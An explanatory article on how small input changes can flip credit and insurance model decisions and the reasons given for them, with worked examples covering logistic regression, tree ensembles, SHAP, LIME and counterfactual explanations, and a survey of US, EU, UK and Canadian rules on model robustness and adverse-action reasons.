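# Robustness of decisions and explanations in banking and insurance models

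## How a small change in an application can flip a decision or its reasons

Banks, card issuers and insurers use statistical models to decide whom to accept and at what price. A credit model uses an application and a credit file to estimate how likely the applicant is to default, meaning fall badly behind on repayments within a set period. An insurance model estimates how much a customer will cost in claims. Robustness here is the degree to which the decision, and any reasons the company gives for it, stay the same when the model's inputs change a little. Those inputs are never exact. A card balance changes from day to day, and many people round their income. A perturbation is a small change to a model's inputs, whatever its cause, and a decision flip is a change of decision that results from one.

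### From application to decision

A lender uses records of what it knew about past customers when they applied, and whether they later defaulted, to fit a function that predicts a new applicant's probability of default. In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), from Wells Fargo's model-risk group, describe the usual rule, in which the lender picks a cut-off and approves applicants whose predicted probability is at or below it. They add that the real process is usually more complicated, and that a person guided by the model may make the final decision. An applicant's margin is the distance between her predicted probability and the cut-off.

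The simplest model in common use is logistic regression. It multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The sum, z, is the log-odds of default: the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability. Getting back to the probability takes one line:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A hypothetical lender's model uses three inputs: card utilisation (the share of an applicant's card limits that she has drawn), the number of late payments, and income in thousands.

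z = −1.5 + 3 × utilisation + 0.5 × late payments − 0.01 × income

The lender declines anyone whose probability of default is at least 0.20, or equivalently whose z is at least −1.386. An applicant has no late payments, an income of 120 and a utilisation of 0.45. Her z is −1.5 + 1.35 + 0 − 1.2 = −1.35, which gives a probability of default of 0.206, so the lender declines her.

The lender then has to tell the applicant why it turned her down. In the United States, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), in its *Comment for 1002.9*, asks for the principal reasons and says that giving more than four is unlikely to help. Lenders typically send them as reason codes, which are short standard statements such as "length of residence". The comment doesn't prescribe how to choose the reasons. One method it accepts is to pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average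 for either all applicants or those who only just passed.

In a linear model, each input contributes its weight times its gap from the average. Suppose the average applicant has a utilisation of 0.30, 0.4 late payments and an income of 163. Utilisation then contributes 3 × (0.45 − 0.30) = +0.45, and income contributes −0.01 × (120 − 163) = +0.43. The applicant's clean payment record contributes 0.5 × (0 − 0.4) = −0.20, which counts in her favour. Utilisation is the top reason, only 0.02 ahead of income.

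| Utilisation | z | Probability of default | Decision | Contribution of utilisation | Contribution of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | −1.35 | 20.6% | Decline | +0.45 | +0.43 |
| 0.44 | −1.38 | 20.1% | Decline | +0.42 | +0.43 |
| 0.43 | −1.41 | 19.6% | Approve | +0.39 | +0.43 |

If her card limits total 10,000, the balance changes by 100 from each row to the next. The top reason changes at a utilisation of 0.4433, and the decision changes at 0.4379. Between those two values, the lender refuses her mainly because of her income, which has not changed.

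The swap does little harm in this example. Moving either utilisation or income to its average, with everything else unchanged, would lower her probability of default to about 14 per cent. Both reasons are therefore true, and a notice with room for four would list both. But an applicant who acts only on the first reason would do something different depending on which came first. Real models also have many more inputs, so a swap between fourth and fifth place can remove a reason from the notice.

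One of the two decisions insurers make about a customer is whether to accept them, which works much like a loan approval. In *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations*, Scher and Trügler (2022) imagine an insurer whose model rejects a customer, who then challenges the rejection. The insurer would like to show that slightly different inputs would have led to the same decision.

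The premium is an amount of money, so the calculation ends differently. Boucher and Coulibaly (2025), in *Comparison of offset and ratio weighted regressions in tweedie models*, write it as a base premium multiplied by one factor, a "relativity", for each characteristic of the customer:

premium = b₀ × r₁ × r₂ × … , where each r = exp(weight × characteristic)

This is the exponential of a weighted sum, so the part inside the exponential looks like the credit model. An insurer can also model only the number of claims this way. *Scaling Laws, Tabular Data and Actuarial Ratemaking Models* (2026) multiplies exp(score) by exposure (the length of cover), whether the score comes from a regression or a neural network. *Balance and Fairness through Multicalibration in Nonlife Insurance Pricing* (2026) separates the technical premium, which is the prediction, from the commercial premium, which is the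 price the insurer decides to charge.

A premium has no cut-off to cross, so counting flips requires first deciding how large a change matters. Scher and Trügler suggest a fixed threshold for such cases. A small change in the application can still make a premium jump. Suppose the base premium is 400, having a garage multiplies it by 0.9, and the age factor drops from 1.3 to 1.1 on a driver's twenty-fifth birthday. On that day, the premium for a driver with a garage falls from 468 to 396.

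### Smooth models and stepped models

*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) describes how conventional scorecards sort utilisation, missed payments and the age of the credit file into categories. Each category has a value, its weight of evidence, that reflects how common it is among defaulters relative to non-defaulters, and a logistic regression weights those values. A logistic regression on the raw numbers would respond smoothly to small changes, but a scorecard's output moves by a whole step when an applicant crosses from one category into the next.

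A tree ensemble consists of nothing but steps. A decision tree sorts applicants through a series of yes-or-no splits (utilisation above 0.5, income below 130) until each one lands in a leaf, and everyone in a leaf gets the same constant. The ensemble adds up many such trees, as *Machine and Deep Learning for Credit Scoring* (2024) sets out:

f(x) = γ₁(x) + γ₂(x) + … + γ_T(x)

Here γ₁(x) is the constant from the leaf of tree 1 that applicant x falls into, and so on for all T trees. A random forest averages trees grown independently on random samples of the data. Gradient boosting adds trees in sequence, each one correcting the errors of the sum so far. The appeal of both methods is their accuracy. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) reviews a decade of benchmarks in which tree ensembles beat neural networks on typical credit data, and describes their lead over logistic regression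 as "material but not overwhelming".

A neural network passes the inputs through layers of simple units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a fixed non-linear function to it. The output of the usual kinds of network has no jumps, though it can change steeply. Nair and colleagues fitted two networks to data on 50,000 simulated card customers, with ten inputs. One had a monotonicity constraint on six inputs, so that more missed payments, for example, could never lower the predicted risk. On fresh data it reached an AUC of 0.797, against 0.787 for the unconstrained network. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter; 0.5 is no better than guessing.) One simulated dataset cannot show that constraints improve accuracy in general, but they did not reduce it here.

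### SHAP, LIME and counterfactual explanations

The contributions in the worked example are a simple case of SHAP, the method that Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced. SHAP is an attribution: it gives each input a number for its contribution to the score. When inputs interact, the contribution of one depends on which others are already in play, and SHAP deals with this by averaging. Let v(S) be the model's expected output when only the inputs in the set S are known, and let M be the number of inputs. The contribution of input i is

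φᵢ = Σ ( |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ) × ( v(S with i added) − v(S) )

where the sum runs over every set S of the other inputs. The factorials make every order of adding the inputs count equally. The results add up to the gap between the model's average output and its output for this applicant. For a linear model with independent inputs the formula collapses to the input's weight times its distance from the mean, as above. The three contributions, 0.45, 0.43 and −0.20, lead from the average log-odds of −2.03 to the applicant's −1.35.

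Lundberg and Lee proved that only these numbers satisfy three reasonable-looking conditions: the contributions must add up to the score, a missing input must get zero, and an input whose effect grows in a new model must not get a smaller number. But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the proof takes v as given. Someone still has to choose what replaces an input that is not in S.

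In lending, the choice of reference can decide which reason ranks first. Nair and colleagues compare each declined applicant with one reference applicant whom the lender would approve, a version of the Shapley method they call Baseline Shapley. In their example, the cut-off is a default probability of 25 per cent, and the reference applicant's probability is 1.6 per cent. For an applicant at 29.4 per cent, the age of her credit file accounts for 59.5 per cent of the gap in log-odds and recent credit inquiries for 31.2 per cent. Sudjianto and Burakov compare a simulated applicant, who has a recent serious delinquency and a utilisation of 53 per cent, with two different reference groups. Delinquency contributes most when she is compared with a broad sample of applicants who only just passed, but revolving credit contributes most when she is compared with just-passing applicants whose payment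 histories are more like hers and whose utilisation averages 27 per cent. Her record and the model are the same in both comparisons, so the stated reason can change even when the application does not.

LIME takes another route. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, fit a simple model around a single case:

1. Draw many altered copies of the case, each with a random selection of its components switched off.
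2. Run the original model on every copy.
3. Weight each copy by its closeness to the case, using exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance and σ sets how local the explanation is.
4. Select a few inputs and fit a linear model to them by weighted least squares. Its coefficients are the explanation.

LIME fits the simple model g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L measures how badly g matches the original model f near the case, π holds the closeness weights, and Ω penalises complexity. The copies are random, so a second run on the same applicant may give different coefficients, and the analyst chooses σ. Nair and colleagues make a more basic objection: for credit refusals, a straight-line fit around the declined applicant is of little use if the nearest approval lies far away.

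A counterfactual explanation leaves the model's workings alone and states what would have to differ for the decision to change. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of an applicant refused a loan on an income of £30,000 who would have got it on £45,000. To find such a statement they search for an altered applicant x′ who is close to the real one, x, but whose output is the target y′:

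minimise over x′: λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

They raise λ until the output is close enough to the target. The distance d adds up the changes in all the inputs, dividing each by that input's median absolute deviation, a measure of how much it typically varies between people. This favours explanations that change only a few inputs.

The applicant with a utilisation of 0.45 has two obvious counterfactuals: a utilisation just over 0.012 lower or an income about 3,630 higher. If utilisation typically varies by 0.20 and income by 40,000, dividing each change by its typical variation gives distances of 0.06 and 0.09, so the explanation is that she needs to pay down her cards. If utilisation typically varies by only 0.10, its distance doubles to 0.12, and the explanation becomes that she needs to earn more.

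Wachter and colleagues also note that researchers run the same search to fool image classifiers. These researchers call the smallest change that flips a classification an adversarial example, or worst-case perturbation. Wachter and colleagues call it "a counterfactual by a different name". A lender that gives an applicant a counterfactual is rightly telling her which perturbation would flip her decision.

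Testing explanations against the model does not settle which one is right, because the tests can disagree. One standard test removes the inputs that an explanation names and measures how far the score falls. Another keeps only those inputs and measures how much of the score remains. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that these two tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Someone therefore has to decide what a reason is supposed to mean before measuring whether it is stable.

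### Two kinds of flip

The decision on the logistic model's applicant flips because her score is close to the cut-off. No choice of model prevents this kind of flip. Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with university admissions in *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*. Wherever the grade boundary lies, two students with almost the same grade can fall on opposite sides of it, so moving the boundary only changes which students are affected.

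An unstable model causes additional flips because its score jumps where nothing material has changed. Suppose a boosted model contains one tree that splits utilisation at 0.50, adding 0.2 to the log-odds above the split and subtracting 0.2 below it. The other trees together give an applicant log-odds of −1.5. With a balance of 4,990 on a limit of 10,000, her total log-odds are −1.7 and her probability of default is 15.4 per cent. With a balance of 5,010, they rise to −1.3 and 21.4 per cent, and the lender declines her. In the logistic model, the same increase of 20 in her balance adds 0.006 to the log-odds.

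The number of people this exposes depends on the model. Under the logistic model, going from 4,990 to 5,010 flips the decision only for applicants whose scores are already within 0.006 of the cut-off. Under the tree model, it flips every decision where the other trees' outputs add up to between −1.586 and −1.186, a band more than sixty times as wide.

Nair and colleagues think this disqualifies stepped models for decisions that need reasons. Two applicants on either side of a split keep the same difference in predicted risk however close together they are, and they see no way to justify that difference to the applicant who loses. They concede that the individual jumps may be small in an ensemble of many trees, which matters because the tree in the example is larger than most. Still, the jumps do not always average out. *CARRE* (2026), a study of customers likely to cancel a service, raised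 a price discount from 0 to 30 per cent in 31 steps for 313 high-risk customers. The response was smooth under logistic regression, but under all three tree ensembles it stayed flat for stretches and then jumped suddenly.

A model's output can also jump and then jump back as one input rises through a tiny range, which is worse than a single jump. Chandra and colleagues call this a glitch. For example, an admissions model might reject an applicant with a grade of 8.6 or 8.7 but admit the same applicant with 8.65. A monotonicity constraint prevents glitches in the inputs it covers, because the output can then move in only one direction as those inputs rise, but it still allows single jumps.

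Chandra and colleagues also tried to separate expected flips from suspicious ones. They took a published tree classifier, trained on benchmark data unrelated to credit, and found flips close to 258 of 2,200 test cases. For 35 of these, nearby training examples had different labels, so a flip was expected. For 137, more than half, the nearby training examples all had the same label, so the surrounding data did not support a flip. The remaining 86 had too few neighbours to judge. These results come from one model on one dataset.

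### Where perturbations come from

Clerical error can be the largest source of change in an application. One late payment recorded against the wrong person adds 0.5 to the log-odds. In the worked example, that is enough to get an otherwise identical applicant refused at a utilisation as low as 0.28.

The timing of a payment can change the decision because card issuers commonly send balances to credit bureaus once a month. If the applicant pays 200 off her cards the day before the report, her utilisation is 0.43 and she gets the loan, but if she pays the day after, it is 0.45 and the lender declines her. Rounding can also change the decision. The lender approves her at a true utilisation of 43.6 per cent, but a system that stores whole percentages records 44 and declines her.

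When a value is missing, the lender has to substitute another. If the applicant's late-payment count is missing and the lender fills in the average of 0.4, her log-odds rise by 0.2, and her probability of default becomes 23 per cent even at a utilisation of 0.43. US rules allow a lender to decide on an incomplete application if it has enough data, but according to the CFPB comment, it cannot then give the missing information as the reason for refusal.

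Applicants with irregular income often revise their estimates of it honestly. If a self-employed applicant counts a late invoice and reports an income of 124,000 instead of 120,000, her refusal at 0.45 becomes an approval. An applicant who invents the extra 4,000 gets the same result, so the model's output does not show which applicant was honest.

In a deliberate misstatement, the person chooses the change, whereas errors and rounding happen by chance. Someone who knows roughly how the model works will look for the easiest change that flips the decision. Scher and Trügler argue that the two cases need different measures of robustness. For chance perturbations, they represent the plausible errors around an applicant as a probability distribution. They then draw many samples from it, run the model on each, and report the share in which the decision changes. Suppose the plausible values of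 the applicant's utilisation follow a bell curve centred on 0.45 with a standard deviation of 0.01. There is then about an 11 per cent chance that the lender approves her, and a 14 per cent chance that it still refuses her but gives income as the first reason.

A worst-case search finds the distance to the nearest flip, which can be a misleading guide to the chance of an accidental flip. One applicant may be very close to the decision boundary in only one direction, while another is farther from it but has it curving around her on several sides. Both can have the same chance of an accidental flip. A linear model avoids this problem because its boundary doesn't curve, though it still matters which inputs are likely to be wrong.

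### Refits, and changes that ought to count

The same application can also get a different decision if the lender retrains the model, on new data or from a new random start, because retraining changes the weights. If the weight on utilisation came out at 2.9 instead of 3, with nothing else changed, the applicant at 0.45 would get her loan.

*Observational Multiplicity* (2025) identifies sampling as one cause: a model trained on a different sample of past customers would approve some people whom the original model would refuse. In *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, Lin and Wang (2025) trained 100 boosted-tree models on the same 30,000 Taiwanese card accounts, changing only the random seed. The models were almost equally accurate, with AUCs from 0.774 to 0.781, but SHAP did not always rank their inputs in the same order. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) keeps both the model and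 the records fixed and varies only how the computer carries out the arithmetic.

Decisions that flip because the application changed need different remedies from those that flip because the lender refitted its model. Better data entry does not prevent flips caused by refitting, and a proof that one model's decision will not flip does not apply to the model that replaces it.

Some changes should flip a decision. A lender that declined everybody would have perfectly robust decisions, but they would not reflect relevant changes in an application. If the applicant really did miss a payment, her estimated risk should go up, and if the record was wrong, correcting it should undo the refusal. The output should also move in the right direction. *Can a small additional claim lower the premium?* (2026) examines insurance models in which one more claim can reduce what the customer pays, even though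 the parts for claim numbers and claim sizes each behave sensibly alone. These models do respond to a material change, but the lower premium could reward people for making small claims.

A decision should change when new information bears on repayment or claims, and it should change in the direction the information supports. Rounding and random seeds carry no such information. Paying 200 off a card is a harder case. It is a real change and reasonable to reward, but it lowers the applicant's predicted risk by only one percentage point. That seems too small a difference to decide between a refusal and a loan, but with the cut-off at 20 per cent, there will always be applicants close enough to it for one point to change the decision.

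## What law and supervisors require of decisions and their reasons

The main US and EU rules on credit and insurance models concern how a company tests its models and what it tells the people it turns down. None of them forbids a lender from refusing one applicant while accepting another whose predicted risk is one percentage point lower. Statutes and regulations are legally binding, while supervisory guidance only describes what a supervisor regards as good practice. A bank that departs from guidance may get questions from its examiners, but the departure alone is not illegal.

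### US guidance on model risk

The plainest official statement about small perturbations comes from US guidance on model risk that no longer applies. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued it in April 2011, and bankers know it by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) later adopted it for the banks it supervises. Under the FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, banks should use sensitivity analysis where it suits the model, which means making small changes to inputs and parameters (such as fitted weights) and checking that the output stays within an expected range. Unexpectedly large changes in output "can indicate an unstable model". The guidance also recommends changing several inputs at once, because they can interact in ways that are hard to foresee.

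A bank that found a model unstable was supposed to know how to respond, and the FDIC lists four options: modify the model, rely on it less, limit its use or develop a new approach. Developers were to demonstrate that a model was "robust and stable", people with no stake in the result were to check their work, and the bank was to repeat the sensitivity tests periodically while the model was in use. The guidance also described the value of reports that give a range of estimates for different input values. For the applicant in the worked example, a plausible utilisation of 0.43 to 0.47 gives a probability of default of 19.6 to 21.6 per cent. A report with that range would show a loan officer that it straddles the cut-off.

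This test would catch the boosted model described earlier, whose output jumps when a balance rises by only 20. The logistic model would pass easily, because one point of utilisation changes the applicant's probability of default by only about half a percentage point, even where that flips the decision. A slightly lower weight on utilisation also changes that probability by less than a percentage point, which can be enough to get her the loan. The guidance defines a model as something that produces "quantitative estimates", so the natural output to test is the probability. A bank that tests only the probability can pass no matter how many applicants are so close to the cut-off that a small change would flip their decisions. The bank also sets the expected range itself, and the guidance includes no test of whether the reasons for a refusal stay the same.

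On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced this text. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, does not mention sensitivity analysis or call for banks to show that a model is robust or stable, though banks can still test how a model responds to changed inputs. The guidance's examples of testing are trying the model on data from outside the sample or period used to build it, comparing alternative assumptions and methods, and assessing data quality. For validation, it mentions interpretability measures, comparison with other models, and comparison of predictions with later outcomes.

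The agencies don't explain the omission. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell describes the new guidance as a shift towards a more flexible, principles-based approach, which would account for the loss of much technical detail. But some named techniques remain, including back-testing, so the move to a shorter, looser text doesn't fully explain the omission.

The omission matters most for models that a bank buys. The Federal Reserve acknowledges that a vendor may not hand over its code, data or methodology. Sensitivity analysis is one of the few checks a bank can still carry out on such a model, because it only requires changing an input, running the model again and looking at the result.

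SR 26-2 is also weaker than the guidance it replaced. Non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism", although a footnote says supervisors can still act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices, that stem from poor management of model risk. An examiner who finds a credit model with large unexplained jumps would therefore have to argue that the model endangers the bank or leads it to break some other rule. The agencies expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The FDIC applied the old guidance to banks with at least $1 billion, and to smaller banks if their use of models was significant, complex or especially risky.

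The definition of model risk has narrowed too. In 2011 it covered any harm that might come from decisions that relied on wrong or misused model outputs, and it now covers only possible "adverse financial consequences associated with models". A decision flip that denies a creditworthy applicant a loan counts for little under the new definition, because the bank loses only the profit on one loan. Both versions, though, concern the soundness of banks, and applicants could never have relied on either.

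SR 26-2 excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. The agencies' stated reason is that these are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers other machine-learning models, so it applies to a gradient-boosted credit model but not to a language model that reads loan applications. An opinion piece in American Banker accepts that rigid use of the 2011 guidance was slowing careful deployment of language models, but objects to "removing a framework without replacing it".

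The OCC partly filled this gap on 4 November 2026 with Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026), which introduced a framework to help examiners evaluate how banks use AI. ("Super intelligence" is the US government's new term for AI in general.) The OCC lists credit decisioning first among the activities covered. In a footnote, it explains that the framework is more applicable to generative and agentic systems and that existing model risk principles apply to the rest, so little has changed for scorecards and tree ensembles.

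The OCC's framework offers considerations for examiners but sets no enforceable standards, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists explainability and reversibility among the factors a bank may weigh when deciding how risky a use is. Monitoring may cover rare events that could cause material harm as well as average performance. This is a sensible way to look for decision flips, which averages tend to hide. The OCC also recognises that a system's opacity can make an outcome harder to explain.

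*Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (NJTODAY.NEWS, 2026) reports a complaint by Better Markets, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, that the guidance does not address AI models that reject creditworthy applicants without a clear reason. The group has also called for independent audits of lending models and a guaranteed explanation of every adverse credit decision made with AI. The audits would be a new requirement, but the explanations mostly would not, because US lenders must already explain refusals to applicants.

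### The US duty to give reasons

That duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the CFPB regulation that implements it, Regulation B. It applies to lenders whatever kind of model they use. A lender that refuses a consumer credit must either state its specific reasons or, under Regulation B, tell her that she has 60 days to ask for them. If she asks, the lender must provide them within 30 days.

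The reasons must also be informative. A lender can't give as a reason that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or that it was following its internal policies, according to the passage of the regulation quoted in a post on BankersOnline. Under the CFPB's official comment, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and the lender may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason. It must name the factor even if the link with creditworthiness is unclear, as it might be for the age of the applicant's car, but it doesn't have to explain how or why the factor counted against the applicant. The comment is an official interpretation of the regulation, and the Act protects lenders who follow such interpretations in good faith.

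These rules do not require lenders to give similar applicants similar reasons. They require the reasons to be accurate, and an explanation can be stable without being accurate. A lender that gave "utilisation" as the reason for every refusal would be consistent, but it would be breaking the law. Reasons can also change and remain accurate, as in the worked example when income overtakes utilisation as the top reason.

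Instability becomes a legal problem when the reasons change but the application doesn't. This can happen with LIME, which uses randomly altered copies of the application, and with some fast versions of SHAP that also use random samples. Suppose a lender runs its explanation software twice on the same refusal, and the fourth reason is recent credit inquiries on the first run but the age of the applicant's credit file on the second. If the notice has room for four reasons, which of these the applicant sees depends on which run the lender uses. Both may be principal reasons, in which case either notice is incomplete, or only one may be, and the software can't reliably identify it. The lender could list five reasons, since the limit of four is only advice, but the same problem may then arise between the fifth and the sixth.

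The two reference groups that the CFPB accepts can also produce different reasons for the same refusal. The worked example used the average of all applicants. Suppose that those who only just passed have an average utilisation of 0.36, 0.3 late payments and an income of 112. The same refusal then looks like this:

| Compared with | Utilisation | Income | Late payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | +0.45 | +0.43 | −0.20 |
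| Applicants who only just passed | +0.27 | −0.08 | −0.15 |

When she is compared with all applicants, her income is nearly as important a reason as her utilisation. When she is compared with those who only just passed, her income counts in her favour, and utilisation is the only reason left. The comment allows both answers, as well as any other method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of either approved method. This is the closest the US rules come to a tolerance for explanations, but the comment sets no number. The standard is also odd, because the two approved methods can give results that are not at all similar.

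A perturbation can also change which part of the lender's process must supply the reasons. Suppose the lender automatically refuses anyone with a probability of default of 20.5 per cent or more, and sends those between 19.5 and 20.5 per cent to a loan officer. With a utilisation of 0.45, the applicant is refused automatically, and the reasons must come from the model. At 0.44, she goes to the loan officer, and if he turns her down, the comment requires reasons from both the model and his review.

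When a lender uses a credit score in a refusal, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to give the applicant a list of up to four key factors that lowered the score, or five if the number of inquiries is one of them. The CFPB says this list does not replace the lender's own reasons. The two can differ because the credit score and the lender's model weigh different things.

Lenders can make their reasons more stable by making them broader. If one reason code covers total utilisation, utilisation on the newest card and the number of cards near their limit, a swap between those inputs doesn't change the reason the applicant receives. The CFPB's sample notice contains a checklist of reasons, such as "insufficient number of credit references provided". However, a reason that is made too broad is no longer specific.

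The bureau addressed this in two circulars. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) states that the complexity of an algorithm does not excuse a lender from giving specific reasons for a credit decision. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) states that lenders that use AI may not rely on the checklist's sample reasons when these "do not accurately or specifically identify" the real ones (CFPB, 2024, in the Federal Register).

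The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. They were among 67 documents covered by the bureau's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). According to the National Consumer Law Center's summary of that notice, the bureau acted on a general policy against issuing guidance and did not question the content of any of the documents. The regulation and the official comment remain, so a lender with an opaque model still has the same duty, although the circulars' explicit warning is gone. Amendments to Regulation B took effect on 21 July 2026, but the three changes described in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* concern other matters, namely claims of discrimination based on a policy's effects, the discouragement of applicants, and special-purpose credit programmes.

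### EU law on robustness and explanation

The EU's AI Act goes further than the US texts by making robustness a legal requirement for some systems. Its main duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk. In finance, Annex III lists systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores, except those used to detect fraud, and systems that assess risk and set prices for individuals in life and health insurance. It doesn't list car insurance, so these duties don't apply to a car insurance model, even if its premiums drop suddenly when a driver turns 25.

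Article 15 requires a high-risk system to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout its life. The system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, particularly those that arise from its interaction with people or other systems. These would seem to include a mistyped income or a late payment recorded against the wrong person. A separate provision covers attacks by unauthorised third parties and calls for measures against adversarial examples where appropriate. The article thus separates chance errors from worst-case perturbations, a distinction close to the one Scher and Trügler draw. An applicant who invents an extra 4,000 of income does not fit clearly under either provision. She is trying to manipulate the output, but lawyers could argue about whether someone filling in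 the lender's own form is an unauthorised third party.

Article 15 does not specify how robust a system must be, so a decision flip does not in itself breach it. But under Article 9, the company that develops the system must test it against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that the company has defined beforehand. Under Article 13, the company's instructions must state the level of robustness that it tested and that users can expect. A bank that buys a credit model should therefore receive a robustness claim that it can check for itself. Technical standards describe formal ways to test such claims.

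These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that came into force in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and the other uses in Annex III (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026). Until then, lenders do not have to comply with Article 15, and nobody knows how strictly the authorities will interpret "as resilient as possible".

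Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), applicants in the EU who are subject to certain fully automated decisions already have a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice interpreted this phrase on 27 February 2025 in Case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth ten euros a month because an automated assessment rated her credit standing as insufficient. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step in the calculation would be enough. A company that claims trade secrets must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the competing interests.

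The Court also suggested that it might be enough to tell the person to what extent different data would have led to a different result, which is a counterfactual explanation. For the applicant with a utilisation of 45 per cent, the lender could say "at 43 per cent, we would have approved you". Regulation B does not require such an explanation, because a US lender need only name the factor.

The judgment does not require flips to be rare, or the counterfactual to remain true after the lender refits its model. Unstable models would still be awkward to explain with counterfactuals. Suppose a glitch makes a model approve the applicant at 43 per cent but refuse her at 42. The lender's sentence would be true, but if she read it as advice and paid her cards down to 42 per cent, she would be refused again.

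The main EU text for the parts of insurance outside the high-risk list is the *Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management*, which the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) published in August 2025. EIOPA addresses it to national supervisors and bases it on existing insurance law, so it creates no new duties. EIOPA expects insurers to look after the accuracy, robustness and explainability of their systems, in proportion to the risk. Car insurance pricing is therefore subject to these expectations, which are softer than the rules for high-risk uses.

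### Guidance in Britain, Canada and US insurance

The Bank of England's supervisory statement SS1/23, in effect since May 2024, sets out five principles for banks that have permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements. The checks it describes include sensitivity testing, which the US agencies dropped from their guidance. Canada's Guideline E-23, which takes effect in May 2027, applies to insurers as well as banks and explicitly covers machine learning.

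In the United States, states handle most insurance regulation. In December 2023, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners adopted a model bulletin on AI that each state can choose to issue. Under the bulletin, regulators expect insurers to have a written programme for managing their AI systems. It lists interpretability, repeatability and robustness among the things insurers might assess, where appropriate, but has no specific test for any of them.

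### Do the rules demand stable outputs?

It would be easy to assume that regulated finance demands stable outputs. The legal texts support a weaker claim.

| Text | Legal force | Stable outputs | Stable reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 guidance, FDIC version | Guidance, replaced in April 2026 | Explicit | Absent |
| SR 26-2, Federal Reserve | Guidance, no criticism for non-compliance | Implied at most | Absent |
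| Regulation B and the CFPB comment | Binding regulation with official interpretation | Absent | Implied by accuracy |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Binding from 2 December 2027 | Explicit, as robustness | Absent |
| GDPR, as read in C-203/22 | Binding | Absent | Implied by accuracy |
| EIOPA opinion | Guidance for supervisors | Explicit, as robustness | Implied at most |
| Bank of England SS1/23 | Supervisory expectation | Explicit | Absent |
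| US insurance commissioners' bulletin | Guidance in states that issue it | Explicit, as one thing to assess | Implied at most |

None of these texts sets a numerical tolerance or directly requires the reasons for a decision to be stable. Where they explicitly call for stability, they mostly do so in guidance. The binding rules in force today cover how a decision is explained, not whether a small change in inputs would alter it. Article 15 will make robustness a binding requirement in the EU, although its use of "robustness" is broader and vaguer than the 2011 test of small changes in inputs.

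Supervisors have some good arguments for not setting numerical limits. In SR 26-2, the agencies point out that a practice that works for one bank may be ineffective at another with different risks. A universal limit would also require a definition of a small change. A change of one percentage point in credit utilisation is small, but a single late payment is a significant change that a sensible model should respond to.

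A limit on the number of flips has other problems. Suppose a regulator ruled that no more than 1 per cent of decisions may flip when utilisation changes by one point. Two lenders could use the same model and cut-off, yet one could pass and the other fail simply because the second attracts more borderline applicants. A lender could also pass by removing utilisation from its model, which would eliminate the flips but probably make its predictions worse.

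When requirements are stated as principles, a company can decide for itself what counts as meeting them. A bank that has not set its expected range in advance can choose one that fits the results. Supervisors can't easily compare banks, because each bank measures something different. A refused applicant cannot point to a specific limit that the lender has breached.

These objections are strong reasons to have each lender choose its own thresholds before it runs the tests, and to let somebody else see them, but not to hold every lender to the same thresholds. The AI Act comes close to the approach they support by requiring thresholds to be defined beforehand. US guidance never went that far, even in 2011.

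The lender in the worked example could declare that a one-point change in utilisation will never move anyone's probability of default by more than 0.8 percentage points. Its logistic model would pass, because such a change can move the probability by at most 0.75 points. The boosted model would fail, because crossing the split at 0.50 can move it by about 6 points. But this tolerance would not help the applicant whom the logistic model refuses at 44 per cent utilisation and would approve at 43. To help her, the lender would need a rule about cases near the cut-off, such as sending them to a loan officer. The GDPR comes nearest to requiring such a rule, because it gives people the right to human intervention in many fully automated decisions, however close they are to the cut-off.

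## Proving that a decision will not flip

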